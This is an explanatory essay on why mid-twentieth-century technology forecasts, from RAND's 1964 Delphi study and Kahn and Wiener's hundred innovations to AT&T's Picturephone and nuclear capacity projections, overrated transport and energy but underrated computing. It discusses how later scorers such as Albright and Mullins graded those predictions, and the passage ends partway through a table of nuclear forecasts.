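# Why mid-century technology forecasts overrated transport and energy but underrated computation

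## What mid-century forecasters expected, and the ways a forecast can be wrong

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what machines and techniques people will have, when they will have them and how widely they will use them. It became an organised activity in the quarter-century after the Second World War, above all in the United States. Engineers, officials and journalists of that period expected supersonic airliners, bases on the Moon and very cheap nuclear power, most of which came late, on a small scale or not at all. They also expected useful computers, but mostly underestimated them.

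### Who made the forecasts

Some of the forecasters worked at research institutes such as RAND, which began as the research arm of the US Air Force and did much of its work on plans for the distant future. Herman Kahn, who had made his name at RAND as a strategist of nuclear war, co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and turned to futurology a few years later (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). At the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the Commission on the Year 2000, led by the sociologist Daniel Bell, published its first papers as an issue of the journal Daedalus, *Toward the Year 2000* (1967). The mood was confident, and Helmer (1967) wrote from RAND in *Analysis of the Future* that planners were replacing "haphazard intuitive gambles" with craftsmanlike analysis.

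Government agencies, companies and magazines also made forecasts. *Popular Mechanics* ran predictions for decades, and one of the best known is *Miracles You'll See In The Next Fifty Years* (Kaempffert, 1950), by the science editor of *The New York Times*.

Bell's 1967 essay contains both halves of the pattern. Bell expected that by 2000 supersonic transport would draw the world closer together and a national computer utility would have "tens of thousands of terminals" in homes and offices, wired to giant central machines. By 2000 tens of millions of American homes had a computer, roughly a thousand times Bell's figure. Predictions about energy were bolder. The mathematician John von Neumann, in a 1955 *Fortune* essay excerpted by Fabius Maximus (2018), thought that "a few decades hence energy may be free". The experts RAND polled for *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and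 Helmer, 1964) expected a permanent lunar base by 1984. Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute included giant supersonic jets without any hedge in their 1967 list of a hundred likely innovations, but to the entry on personal pagers they added, in brackets, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones".

In the late 1990s the British economist John Kay revisited that Hudson list in *The future is not what it used to be*. Much of the electronics had arrived, including fax machines, real-time banking, fast data processing and the pocket phone, but Kay found that very little had arrived in transport, power, materials and daily life. Travellers crossed the Atlantic by liner in 1939 and by jet in six hours in 1969, and thirty years later the flight was much the same, with better seats. Kay concluded that anyone who had projected the historic pace of change forward from 1966 would have expected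 far more than happened. Electronics was the exception: "In only one – admittedly large – area would you have underestimated the pace of change".

The observation is a good one, but it rests on one reader's judgement of one list, and Kay was using it to make a different point, that believers in the "new economy" of the 1990s had mistaken progress in electronics for progress in general. It also needs a correction. Kay credited the Hudson forecasters with foreseeing the importance of information technology, but faulted them for missing miniaturisation and the personal computer and imagining only terminals attached to a central machine. The list does include computers that homes and businesses would share and pay for by the hour or the job, but it also includes home computers that would "run" the household and communicate with the outside world. That entry is only one line out of a hundred,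 and it doesn't suggest how cheap home computers would become.

### Four ways to be wrong

Forecasters could imagine a technology and still misjudge how big it would become, so "overrated" and "underrated" are imprecise terms that conflate at least four separate mistakes.

A forecaster can be right about a technology but wrong about its date, as happened with the electronic newspaper. According to Wang's *Technological predictions*, *Popular Mechanics* described radio delivering the paper each morning to a machine in the home in 1938, with only "certain technical details" left to perfect. In 1964 RAND's experts relegated the home facsimile newspaper to a list of things conceivable by 2100, and by 1967 Bell was citing it as a typical gadget that had failed to appear. Newspapers were putting their pages on the web in the 1990s, so the magazine had expected the technology more than half a century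 too early and RAND's experts had expected it too late.

A forecaster can also be right about capability (whether anyone can do a thing at all) but wrong about deployment (how widely people do it). In 1964 the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted what the world would be like in 2014, and Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* (2014) found that many of his predictions were neither hits nor plain misses. For example, he expected moving pavements in city centres. Engineers can build them, and airports have them, but city streets do not.

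Forecasters often misjudge how a technology will be used because they misjudge its cost. Von Neumann was right that reactors would generate electricity, but he underestimated how much it would cost. In computing, forecasters overestimated the cost. A shared central machine with terminals makes sense when processing is expensive, because nobody can afford a processor that sits idle most of the day. Once processing becomes nearly free, that reason for sharing disappears, and cost no longer limits how many people can have their own computer.

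Finally, forecasters can miss developments that nobody, or almost nobody, thought of. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that a study like theirs could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to extrapolate from the present. Scientific American gives the internet as the great thing Asimov missed. Such claims need checking, because a thorough search often turns up somebody who did foresee the development. Wang lists cellphones among the things people did not see coming, but the magazine *Changing Times* predicted hand-held portable phones in 1960. Developments that nobody predicted are also missing from lists of old predictions, so they can't be marked wrong. Someone scoring such a list will find the lunar base but not the search engine, so scored lists tend to make the forecasters' record on computing look better than it was.

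### The videophone

The video telephone shows how a prediction can be right on one of these counts and wrong on others. The idea is nearly as old as the telephone. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* traces it to an 1878 *Punch* cartoon, and *The Long History of Video Chats* (Uenuma, 2020) reports that engineers first demonstrated it in 1927. AT&T, the American telephone company, showed its Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964 and opened public booths in three cities that year, charging $16 to $27 for three minutes. In 1970 it began selling a version for offices and homes, starting in Pittsburgh.

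AT&T officials predicted 100,000 Picturephone subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. (Digital Trends gives a lower forecast of 50,000 sets for 1975, but the same million for 1980.) A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33. Chicago, a bigger market, peaked at 453 in early 1973, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II*. AT&T stopped the project that year, after spending an estimated $500 million.

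The service had several clear problems. It cost $160 a month before call charges, for a black-and-white picture of 250 lines on a screen about five inches square. The picture used about 300 times the bandwidth of the voice, so each set needed three pairs of wires instead of the usual one, and an amplifier every mile. A videophone is also useful only if the other party has one, and 33 sets in a city allow only 528 possible pairings. Invention & Technology adds that most people did not want callers to see them.

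AT&T's Picturephone forecast was right about capability. In *Anatomy of a failure*, Noll, who writes partly from personal experience of visual communication, calls the Picturephone a market failure but an impressive technical success. The forecast was wrong about the date by decades. *Service Costly, Transmitted Image Far From Perfect* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) still described the weekly video call to grandma as a dream, and a colour model that AT&T brought out in 1992 also failed. The forecast of use was far too high for 1985 and far too low for 2020, by which time Zoom, Skype and FaceTime were part of daily life. The cost forecast was likewise too optimistic at first and too pessimistic later, since a video call now adds little or nothing to the price of an internet connection that people already have. The forecast also showed a failure of imagination, because AT&T pictured a special telephone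 on special wires, whereas people eventually used software on computers and phones they had bought for other reasons.

Sceptics were wrong too. Looking back some time after 2000, Invention & Technology judged that video calling would stay a niche product because people did not care for it. This judgement fairly summarised forty years of evidence, but it was wrong within about two decades. The evidence came from an expensive, poor-quality service with hardly anyone to call, so it was a weaker guide than it seemed to whether people would use a good, free one.

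### Hit rates, calibration and base rates

The simplest measure of a set of predictions is its hit rate, the share that came true within the time allowed. For predictions from this period, it is often hard to tell whether they came true. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) gives an example from the RAND study, which forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. A hit rate also depends on how hard the questions were, since anyone can score well with easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion.

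A hit rate also doesn't show whether a forecaster was overconfident. If half of a person's predictions came true, that is a good result if they held each at 50 per cent confidence and a bad one if they held each at 90. A forecaster is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches the share of claims that come true. Of a hundred independent claims held at 90 per cent, a well-calibrated forecaster should see about 90 come true, and luck alone would seldom move the count by more than six either way. Kahn and Wiener suggested that they would agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the claims on their list, but later judges counted about 45 per cent as correct. Few forecasters of the time put a number on their confidence, so even this rough comparison is impossible for most of them.

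A base rate is how often claims of a given kind have come true, and the reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. If, say, 45 of 100 old technology forecasts came true, then 45 per cent is a reasonable starting point for judging a new one, before looking at its merits. But Kay's reading of the Hudson list suggests that the electronics entries did much better than the transport entries, so a forecaster who uses only the electronics entries will start with a much higher rate than one who uses the whole list. No rule settles which class is right. The choice is especially hard for artificial intelligence, which can be classed as computing, where forecasters expected too little, or as thinking machines, where many of them expected too much too soon.

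The period also produced the Delphi study, which surveys experts in several anonymous rounds and shows them a summary of each round before the next, so that they can learn from each other's reasons without giving way to rank, eloquence or the majority. For the 1964 study, Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who answered, roughly half were RAND staff or consultants. They formed six panels, each of which received four questionnaires about two months apart. The panel on scientific breakthroughs first proposed inventions that might appear in the next fifty years. Each expert then estimated the probability of each invention for each of several periods, and the organisers used these estimates to work out the year when the expert thought the chance reached 50 per cent. They reported the median of those years and the range covering the middle half of the answers. In later rounds,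 experts who disagreed with the majority gave their reasons, and the others could respond.

Opinion converged on questions that four of the panels answered more than once, with the middle range of answers typically shrinking to about five-eighths of its original width. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, however, and the estimates could be unstable. The panel's median date for the widespread use of drugs that alter personality, for example, moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. The organisers had reworded the question along the way and could not say how much this had changed the answers. They also conceded that they had sometimes asked for a single date for things that were bound to develop gradually, so one expert could give the date when something would become possible and another the date when it would be in use.

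### Experts and illustrators

The standard complaint about mid-century forecasters is that they promised flying cars. In the Straight Dope Message Board thread *Why were midcentury futurist predictions — like flying cars — so wrong?*, one contributor reasonably objected that no serious futurist promised them after the 1920s. Editors wanted appealing pictures, which flying cars provided, and later generations mistook the pictures for a promise.

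The objection goes too far as stated. Kahn and Wiener's list includes individual flying platforms. Kaempffert, a science editor on a leading newspaper, gave his town of the year 2000 a family helicopter pad on top of the garage, according to the radio series The Engines of Our Ingenuity. But the objection is partly right. Bell made much the same complaint in 1967, when the year 2000 had become a craze in the press and articles about it were full of gadgets. He thought that, in its gadgets, the United States of 2000 would be more like that of 1967 than different from it.

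In practice, the two kinds of forecast got mixed together. Turchin's *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future* reproduces a 1950 item from *Popular Mechanics* in which the reader boards a car under Times Square and gets out about an hour later in San Francisco. The item was based on a remark by Irving Langmuir, a noted physicist at General Electric, that there was "no fundamental reason" why people could not travel through a vacuum tube at 2,000 to 5,000 miles an hour. Langmuir was making a point about physics and gave no date or price, but the magazine turned it into a journey with a suitcase and an escalator. Experts could make the same leap themselves. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a women's political club that by 2000 housewives would probably have a robot maid with one large eye and several arms.

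So a forecaster's credentials do not settle how a prediction should be classified. It matters more whether the person was answering a definite question, with a date attached, for someone who meant to use the answer. Magazine predictions seldom meet that test, and anthologists have selected the ones still in circulation for being charming or absurd. Wang's impression from one such anthology is that most predictions made before 1950 came true and most later ones did not, except those about communications. That fits Kay's pattern, but Wang warns that the source is a picture book, and a hit rate cannot be calculated from such a selection. The popular press was also not always the worse guide, since *Popular Mechanics* foresaw call forwarding and voice mail in 1958.

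The record of expert forecasts, unlike that of popular ones, bears on how far to trust experts now. Expert forecasts also had consequences at the time. An editor lost nothing when a prediction that readers would own helicopters proved wrong, but Gordon and Helmer undertook their study because guesses about the next ten to fifty years were already shaping decisions on weapons, schools and the rebuilding of cities.

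## Lists of predictions scored after the fact

One way to check Kay's impression of the Hudson list is to score old predictions individually as right or wrong, as several people have done. Their samples and scoring rules differ considerably, but they have repeatedly found that slightly under half of the predictions were right.

An early study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compared Americans' predictions about new technologies and their effects with what had happened since. These predictions came before the mid-century forecasts discussed here. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. This standard is lenient, since a prediction still on its way in the 1970s could be decades late. General technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, and specialist knowledge was unrelated to it. People who predicted no change did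 about as well as people who predicted change. Predictions of a technology's social effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

So a 1960s forecaster who got a little under half of a list right did about as well as earlier generations had. Post-war enthusiasm isn't needed to explain the low score, though any difference between fields still needs an explanation.

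### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The best evidence of such a difference comes from *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), in which Albright scored the list Kay had read. Kahn and Wiener had described its hundred items as "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Albright asked eight people from industry and universities, with experience in a range of sciences, to mark each item independently on a five-point scale. A 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, and a 2 ("Okay") meant a good one that had also come true. A 3 meant "Not Yet", a 4 meant plain wrong, and a 5 meant that the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. An item counted as a hit if its average mark was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred passed.

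The rule can give slightly strange results because the scale combines whether a thing happened with how impressive it was to predict it. If seven judges give an item a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the item fails, although all but one of the judges think it happened. If four judges give a 1 and four give a 3, the average is exactly 2 and the item passes, although half of them think it hasn't happened. Muehlhauser points out that averaging marks of this kind is technically improper, but doubts that it affects the overall picture.

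An independent count supports that view. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston who had worked with Albright, was surprised by the low score and graded the hundred items alone, trying to be strict. Hines found that 49 per cent had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25 per cent had come close.

Albright's judges differed greatly in how many items they judged correct. They agreed most on items with a clear meaning, such as direct broadcasts from satellites to home receivers, and least on vague ones, such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which a lenient judge could count as correct if any new exercise class had appeared.

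Albright then sorted the items into nine fields, listed in the Bell Labs abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). The judges counted about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication as correct. In every other field, the figure was about 50 per cent or lower. The four highest-rated items were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasting to homes, and a broad entry on uses for lasers and masers. The four lowest-rated were human hibernation for months or years, human hibernation for hours or days, cheap and reasonably effective missile defence from the ground, and the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining and power generation.

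Albright's study supports one reader's impression with ratings from eight judges, but it supports only half of the pattern. Its fields include aerospace and infrastructure and transport, but not energy, so it gives no hit rate for energy. Transport's hit rate was 50 per cent or less, but so were those for health, materials, defence, biotechnology, the environment and lifestyle. On this evidence, computing and communication were the exception, and transport was an ordinary case of the general tendency to expect too much.

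A few judgements can also change the figures for single fields a lot, because a hundred items spread over nine fields average only about eleven per field. If computers and communication had fifteen items, for example, 80 per cent would mean twelve correct predictions, and rejudging three of those as wrong would lower the figure to 60 per cent.

Scoring predictions as right or wrong can detect overrating, because a prediction is marked wrong when the technology falls short of it, but it records most underrating as success. "Pervasive business use of computers" passes whether every large company has a computer or every employee has one on the desk and another in a pocket. Kahn and Wiener's hit rate of 80 per cent shows that they were accurate about computing, but they could still have underrated its scale.

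By 1967, computing and communication already had sustained trends of rising capability and falling cost, which Albright thinks made accurate long-range forecasts possible. If that is right, the computing entries on the list are an example of good forecasting. A claim that Kahn and Wiener underrated computers would have to rest on something other than the hit rate, such as the quantities, prices or dates they had in mind.

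### What Kahn and Wiener expected

A hit rate of 45 per cent is embarrassing only if the forecasters expected a much higher one. Kahn and Wiener agreed with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates that each of the hundred items had "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000. Agreeing that an item is very likely is different from being certain of it, so they should have expected fewer than 90 to 95 hits. If "a great likelihood" meant a chance of between 65 and 90 per cent, they should have expected roughly 60 to 85.

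Muehlhauser prefers the stronger reading because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely but important possibilities". Kahn and Wiener described these as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Even money means odds of 1 to 1, so a factor of five either way gives odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or probabilities from about 17 to 83 per cent. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, the forecasters must have given each of the original hundred a chance above 83 per cent.

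The argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on one parenthetical remark. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that items on the second list were generally less likely than those on the first, with some overlap. They also wrote that they were not attempting to "predict" any particular aspect of the future in the book, although Muehlhauser finds hundreds of statements in it that read most naturally as predictions.

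Still, the forecasters look overconfident unless their predictions are scored very generously. On the mild reading, they expected at least 60 hits and got about 45. The gap closes only if every item that Hines called close also counts as a hit, which brings the total to 74. On Muehlhauser's reading, they did much worse than ordinary people do in laboratory tests of calibration, where untrained subjects who say they are 90 per cent sure of their answers to fairly hard general-knowledge questions tend to be right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

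Overconfidence and ignorance are separate faults, as Karnofsky argues about this same list in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Someone who gets 45 per cent of a set of bold predictions right may know a good deal about the future and still be foolish to present them as near-certainties.

### Scoring the date as well

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) assessed whether predicted events had happened at about the right time, whereas Albright's judges had to decide whether they had happened by 2000. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned the work from Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, and chose the documents. The team extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead from sixteen of these documents, which ranged from the RAND study of 1964 to an American intelligence report of 2000. They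 judged 761 of the forecasts specific enough to assess and established what had happened for 435.

A forecast counted as a hit if the event occurred within 30 per cent of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1964 about 1984 looked twenty years ahead, so the event had to occur within six years of 1984, between 1978 and 1990. Forecasts that gave a range of dates had to come true within that range.

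Just over a third of the 435 predictions passed. The RAND Delphi study scored 11 out of 61, or 18 per cent (Mullins elsewhere gives 16 per cent, which would be 10 hits). Kahn and Wiener's book scored 12 out of 32, but this does little to confirm Albright's result because the two studies mostly covered different kinds of prediction. Many of the 32 are figures for population and the labour force, such as the share of the world's people who would live in Asia, rather than items from the list of innovations.

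The RAND score is so low partly because forecasts that were too cautious count as failures, the same as forecasts of things that never happened, such as the permanent lunar base. The panel expected a worldwide satellite relay system by 1984, but Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, had global coverage in 1969, nine years before the scoring window opens. The panel also expected automated libraries to be finding and reproducing material for researchers by 1984. That forecast counts as a failure too, because Mullins's team dated the first such networks to 1971.

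These early arrivals, in networks and satellites, are direct evidence that the RAND panel underrated communication and information technology, which Albright's method could not provide. But the panel was too optimistic about machines that would do the work of translators, teachers and managers. It expected automatic translation to be improving world communication by 1984, and Mullins's team judged that this happened around 2009, when Google's translation service reached more than forty languages. The panel also expected sophisticated teaching machines to be in general use and machines to be making some management decisions by 1984, and neither happened on time.

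In a short article on RAND's own study, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) concluded that many of the predictions had come true, and gave automated translators as an example. Mullins's team counted the translation forecast as a miss because it was off by 25 years. Both verdicts are defensible, but only Mullins's helps someone decide whether to plan around a forecast, because the date matters for planning. Bauman also noted that the study's population forecast was too low. It predicted 8 billion people by 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020.

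### Early, late and never

Mullins concluded that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This seems to contradict Scientific American's look back at Asimov, which concluded that almost every new technology takes longer than science-fiction writers imagine. The two can be reconciled because an error in years can be calculated only for an event that has happened. Crewed flights past Mars, fusion power and mining on the Moon have no arrival date, so the calculation excludes them. Including such forecasts would shift the overall result towards forecasting too early.

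Expert forecasts, nearly all of which came from the RAND study, even tended to be too late when the event did happen. Mullins counted 19 such cases, after setting aside extreme outliers, and the events happened on average about six years before the forecast date. Part of that gap comes from unclear wording. Mullins's team dated two of the 19 events to 1961, three years before the study appeared. These were small tactical nuclear weapons and drugs that control personality, which the team took to mean lithium. The RAND experts presumably meant something more advanced. Without those two, the average is about four years. The experts seem to have made only modest timing errors on the events that happened, and their serious errors were in forecasting events that did not.

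Mullins also compared each forecasting method with a random guess, which would succeed 21 per cent of the time, and reported that every method did better. The statistics don't support this for experts, who scored 17 per cent after outliers were removed. That score was not significantly worse than guessing, but it was not better. The comparison is unfair to the experts, though, because the random guesser only has to date an event that is certain to happen within 59 years, while the RAND panel had to decide whether a lunar base would happen at all.

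### Why broad categories can't settle the question

Mullins's samples are too small to test the pattern by subject. Forecasts about energy succeeded 31 per cent of the time (10 of 32) and forecasts about technology 37 per cent (47 of 128), a gap of six points that could easily be chance.

The categories also hide any difference between computing and transport, because "technology" groups computers with lunar bases, vaccines and anti-submarine warfare. Two NASA reports on space technology from the mid-1970s supplied 65 of the verified forecasts, which would be about half of the technology category if all of them were classified there. The energy forecasts are also poorly suited to this question. Almost half of the 32 come from a single international workshop in 1977, which dealt with oil and gas supplies after the 1973 price shock and had little to do with the atomic optimism of the 1950s.

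An earlier project by the same consultancy, which examined 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense, did compare technologies. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) reported that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic systems were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies, but said that their data could not explain why. Of the nine attributes they examined, only the forecasting method and the length of the forecast had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, so the advantage of computing is suggestive at best. It agrees with Albright's result from a different set of forecasts, and is weak evidence against the idea that forecasters routinely expected computers later than they arrived, since accuracy in this study partly means getting the date right.

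The consultancy's two projects had different results on other questions. Fye and colleagues found short forecasts more accurate than long ones, but Mullins looked only at forecasts of ten years or more and found almost no difference between those of ten years and those of more than twenty. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods best at predicting when. But in Mullins's sample only a third of the expert forecasts had come about at all, compared with two-thirds of those that extended a numerical trend. This is probably because almost all the expert forecasts in the sample came from the RAND study, with its long list of space missions, so the comparison is weak evidence about experts in general.

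### Three science-fiction writers

Most of these lists came from institutions. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how accurate predictions had been from people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for having been right about it. He had a stake in the answer, because sceptics of his views on AI had cited the poor record of past futurists. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, all famous for their fiction, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction.

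Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions, both with software and by hand. The scorers marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1, for a claim already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to base it on. They also separated claims about what technology would be able to do from claims about how it would interact with the economy or culture.

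Karnofsky's summary covers predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and leaves the ambiguous ones out of the percentages:

| Predictions | Asimov | Clarke | Heinlein |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 23 of 52 (44%) | 129 of 277 (47%) | 19 of 60 (32%) |
| What technology can do | 11 of 15 (73%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Difficult | 10 of 21 (48%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |
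| Difficult, technological and dated | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

Together, the three writers were right 44 per cent of the time, almost exactly the rate that Albright's judges gave Kahn and Wiener. Leech (2022), in the project report *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, described them as not great but not terrible.

All three were more accurate about what technology would be able to do than about how it would interact with the economy and culture. Subtracting the second row of the table from the first leaves 61 correct predictions out of 173 about the economy and culture, or 35 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for technology alone. Wise had found the same difference in the forecasts of 1890 to 1940. This suggests that forecasters have long been better at predicting what technology will be able to do than how it will be deployed and with what consequences, and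 that the weakness is not limited to computing.

The high scores in the table are less reliable than they look. Asimov's 83 per cent excludes four ambiguous predictions and falls to 50 per cent if they count as misses. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. A few ratings are also subjective. In 1964, Clarke predicted that communications satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. Arb first rated this prediction as difficult but later lowered the rating. Karnofsky finds the prediction impressive and disagrees with the change.

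Heinlein's record shows that a prediction can be correct but worthless. He got credit for predicting that nobody would travel through time. He also predicted in one place that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that it would be conquered, so one of the two predictions was bound to be right.

Arb didn't score the predictions by field, so its results can't show whether these writers overrated transport and underrated computers. The examples Karnofsky quotes mostly fit that pattern. Asimov correctly predicted that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books, but he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface. Clarke was right about the satellites but wrongly expected factories to use cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea. However, Karnofsky chose these examples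 to give a flavour of the material, and at least one doesn't fit the pattern. In the same set of predictions for 2014, Asimov said that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars, which is more cautious than anything the RAND panel said about the planet.

### Strict and lenient graders

Different graders can give the same forecaster very different scores. The clearest case is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, though his predictions come from a later period. According to Hines, Kurzweil claimed to have been exactly right 78 per cent of the time and wrong only 3 per cent. Karnofsky reports two outside assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. Among those for 2009, roughly as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. Among those for 2019, the false outnumbered the true by nearly three to one. A still harsher grader judged 7 per cent of a list correct, where an admirer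 had cited 86 per cent.

A gap that wide presumably comes partly from the choice of list and partly from how much credit a grader gives a prediction that came roughly true. The harsh grader took names from a list of well-known futurists, and none of those whose predictions were definite enough to grade scored above 10 per cent. Arb's three novelists scored between 32 and 47 per cent. The graders, periods and predictions all differ, so these scores are weak evidence that novelists forecast better than professionals. Some of the marks in Arb's project were also disputed. One critic objected that the scorers had marked a 1949 prediction by Heinlein as wrong only because they took it to mean mass space travel, and Karnofsky also disagreed with some of the marks.

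Futurists give their own forecasts higher scores than most outsiders do. Hines and some colleagues had scored theirs at about 67 per cent, and the contrast with Albright's figure led Hines to return to Kahn and Wiener's list. Hit rates from different graders are therefore hard to compare. Differences between fields are more reliable when the same people score them under the same rule, so the gap between Albright's 80 per cent and 50 or less is more informative than either number alone.

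### Wording, choice of items and silence

Mullins's team tried to control for vagueness with a dictionary that defined "several" as four to ten, "significant" as more than 15 per cent and "substantial" as more than 30 per cent. Even so, 41 per cent of the forecasts they verified needed at least moderate interpretation, and the results were not always consistent. For the RAND forecast that regional weather control would be past the experimental stage by 2000, the team decided that a programme need not be proven to work. They dated the event to 1971, when a rain-making scheme began in Texas, so the forecast counts as a miss for being decades too late. For the forecast that armies would be able to manipulate the weather, they required conclusive evidence that anyone can, found none, and counted it as a miss because it never came true.

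The choice of forecasts affects a list's score as much as their wording does. The 61 RAND forecasts include a permanent lunar base, crewed flights past Mars, crewed flights past Venus, laboratories in deep space, a landing on Mars and mining on the Moon. All six missed because of one mistaken belief, that crewed spaceflight would keep expanding after the first landings. Excluding them raises the study's hit rate only from 18 to 20 per cent, but a list with more space forecasts would have scored lower, and one with more communications forecasts might have scored much higher. Mullins's rules also excluded forecasts that said only that something "may" or "could" happen. This is sensible, since such forecasts can't be marked wrong, but it leaves cautious forecasters underrepresented.

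Scored lists are weakest at capturing doubts and omissions, which are the usual ways people underrate a technology. None of the forecasts in Mullins's data said that something would not happen before a certain date, so a belief that ordinary households would never want a computer could not have lowered anyone's score.

A numerical forecast is more revealing because it can be shown to be too high or too low. In their 1967 book, Kahn and Wiener projected that 42 per cent of American women would be in the labour force in 2000. Mullins's team found that the rate had already reached 42 per cent by 1968.

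## Numerical forecasts of energy and transport compared with what happened

In 1972 the US Department of the Interior forecast that the country would use 201 exajoules of energy in 2000 (an exajoule is a million trillion joules). Actual use was about 105. According to Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002), the department's analysts extrapolated the growth rate of the previous two decades, 3.6 per cent a year, to the end of the century.

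Growth of 3.6 per cent a year multiplies a quantity by 2.69 over 28 years, so a forecast of 201 exajoules implies a starting point of about 75. The true figure after 28 years was 105, which takes growth of only 1.2 per cent a year. Because the difference of 2.4 percentage points compounds, the forecast would have been only about 26 per cent too high after ten years but was nearly double the true figure after 28.

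Even that understates the mistake, because the country was already using about 75 exajoules when the analysts made their forecast and they only had to predict the increase. They expected use to grow by 126 exajoules, about four times the actual increase of about 30.

### Other forecasts of energy use

In *What Can History Teach Us?* (2002), Craig, Gadgil and Koomey reviewed American energy forecasts that looked at least two decades ahead and found that most were too high. When they added actual energy use in 2000 to a 1979 government review's graph of dozens of forecasts, it fell at the very bottom of the range. Almost none of the forecasters had considered so low a figure plausible, so they had misjudged their own uncertainty as well as the total.

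Forecasts made after the 1973 oil embargo were also far too high, so failure to foresee the embargo cannot be the whole explanation. One of Interior's forecasters revised its forecast in 1975 to allow for higher oil prices and new government policies, and still expected consumption of 172 exajoules in 2000. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgensen forecast 168, about 60 per cent too high, although the oil and electricity prices they assumed for 2000 were roughly right. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that models of this type give the correct consumption only when given energy prices several times higher than the real ones. The modellers had underestimated how far people would cut their energy use at a given price, largely by buying more efficient equipment.

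In an earlier forecast, from 1963, the research institute Resources for the Future projected steady growth in energy use to 2000. Actual use grew faster than projected until 1970 and much more slowly afterwards, so the projection was too low at first, almost exactly right in 1980 and about a third too high by 2000. The method was wrong, although a check in 1980 alone would have suggested it was right.

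French officials also overestimated electricity demand. Global Chance, a French association critical of nuclear power, reports that official forecasters in 1964 expected electricity use to double every ten years, which put their figure for 1985 about a third too high. The 1973 report that launched France's large reactor programme predicted demand of 750 terawatt-hours in 2000, but actual demand was about 430. Global Chance has a reason to pick out embarrassing forecasts, but the errors are much like the American ones.

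The best-known exception is the physicist Amory Lovins's "soft path" scenario of the 1970s, which came very close to actual American energy use in 2000. Lovins was arguing that a low-energy future was possible and desirable. The scenario's details were less accurate than its total. It had energy use falling by the end of the century, but actual use rose by 1.7 per cent a year during the 1990s. Lovins also expected nuclear power to have disappeared and renewable sources to supply far more than they did.

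### Nuclear capacity

Forecasts of nuclear power were much less accurate. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency responsible for developing civilian reactors, expected the United States to have between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large reactor. The country had about 98 gigawatts in 2000, so even the low end of the forecast was more than eight times the actual capacity.

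The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Energy Center Site Survey-1975* (1976) contains other forecasts from the 1970s. GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives a later government expectation from just before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

| Year | Forecast or scenario | Gigawatts in 2000 | Multiple of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | AEC | 825–1,500 | 8–15 |
| 1974 | AEC, four cases | 850–1,400 | 9–14 |
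| 1974 | Ford Foundation, past growth continues | 653–818 | 7–8 |
| 1974 | Ford Foundation, conservation scenarios | 49–180 | 0.5–1.8 |
| 1975 | Energy Research and Development Administration | 625–1,250 | 6–13 |
| 1979 | Government expectation before Three Mile Island | 340 | 3.5 |

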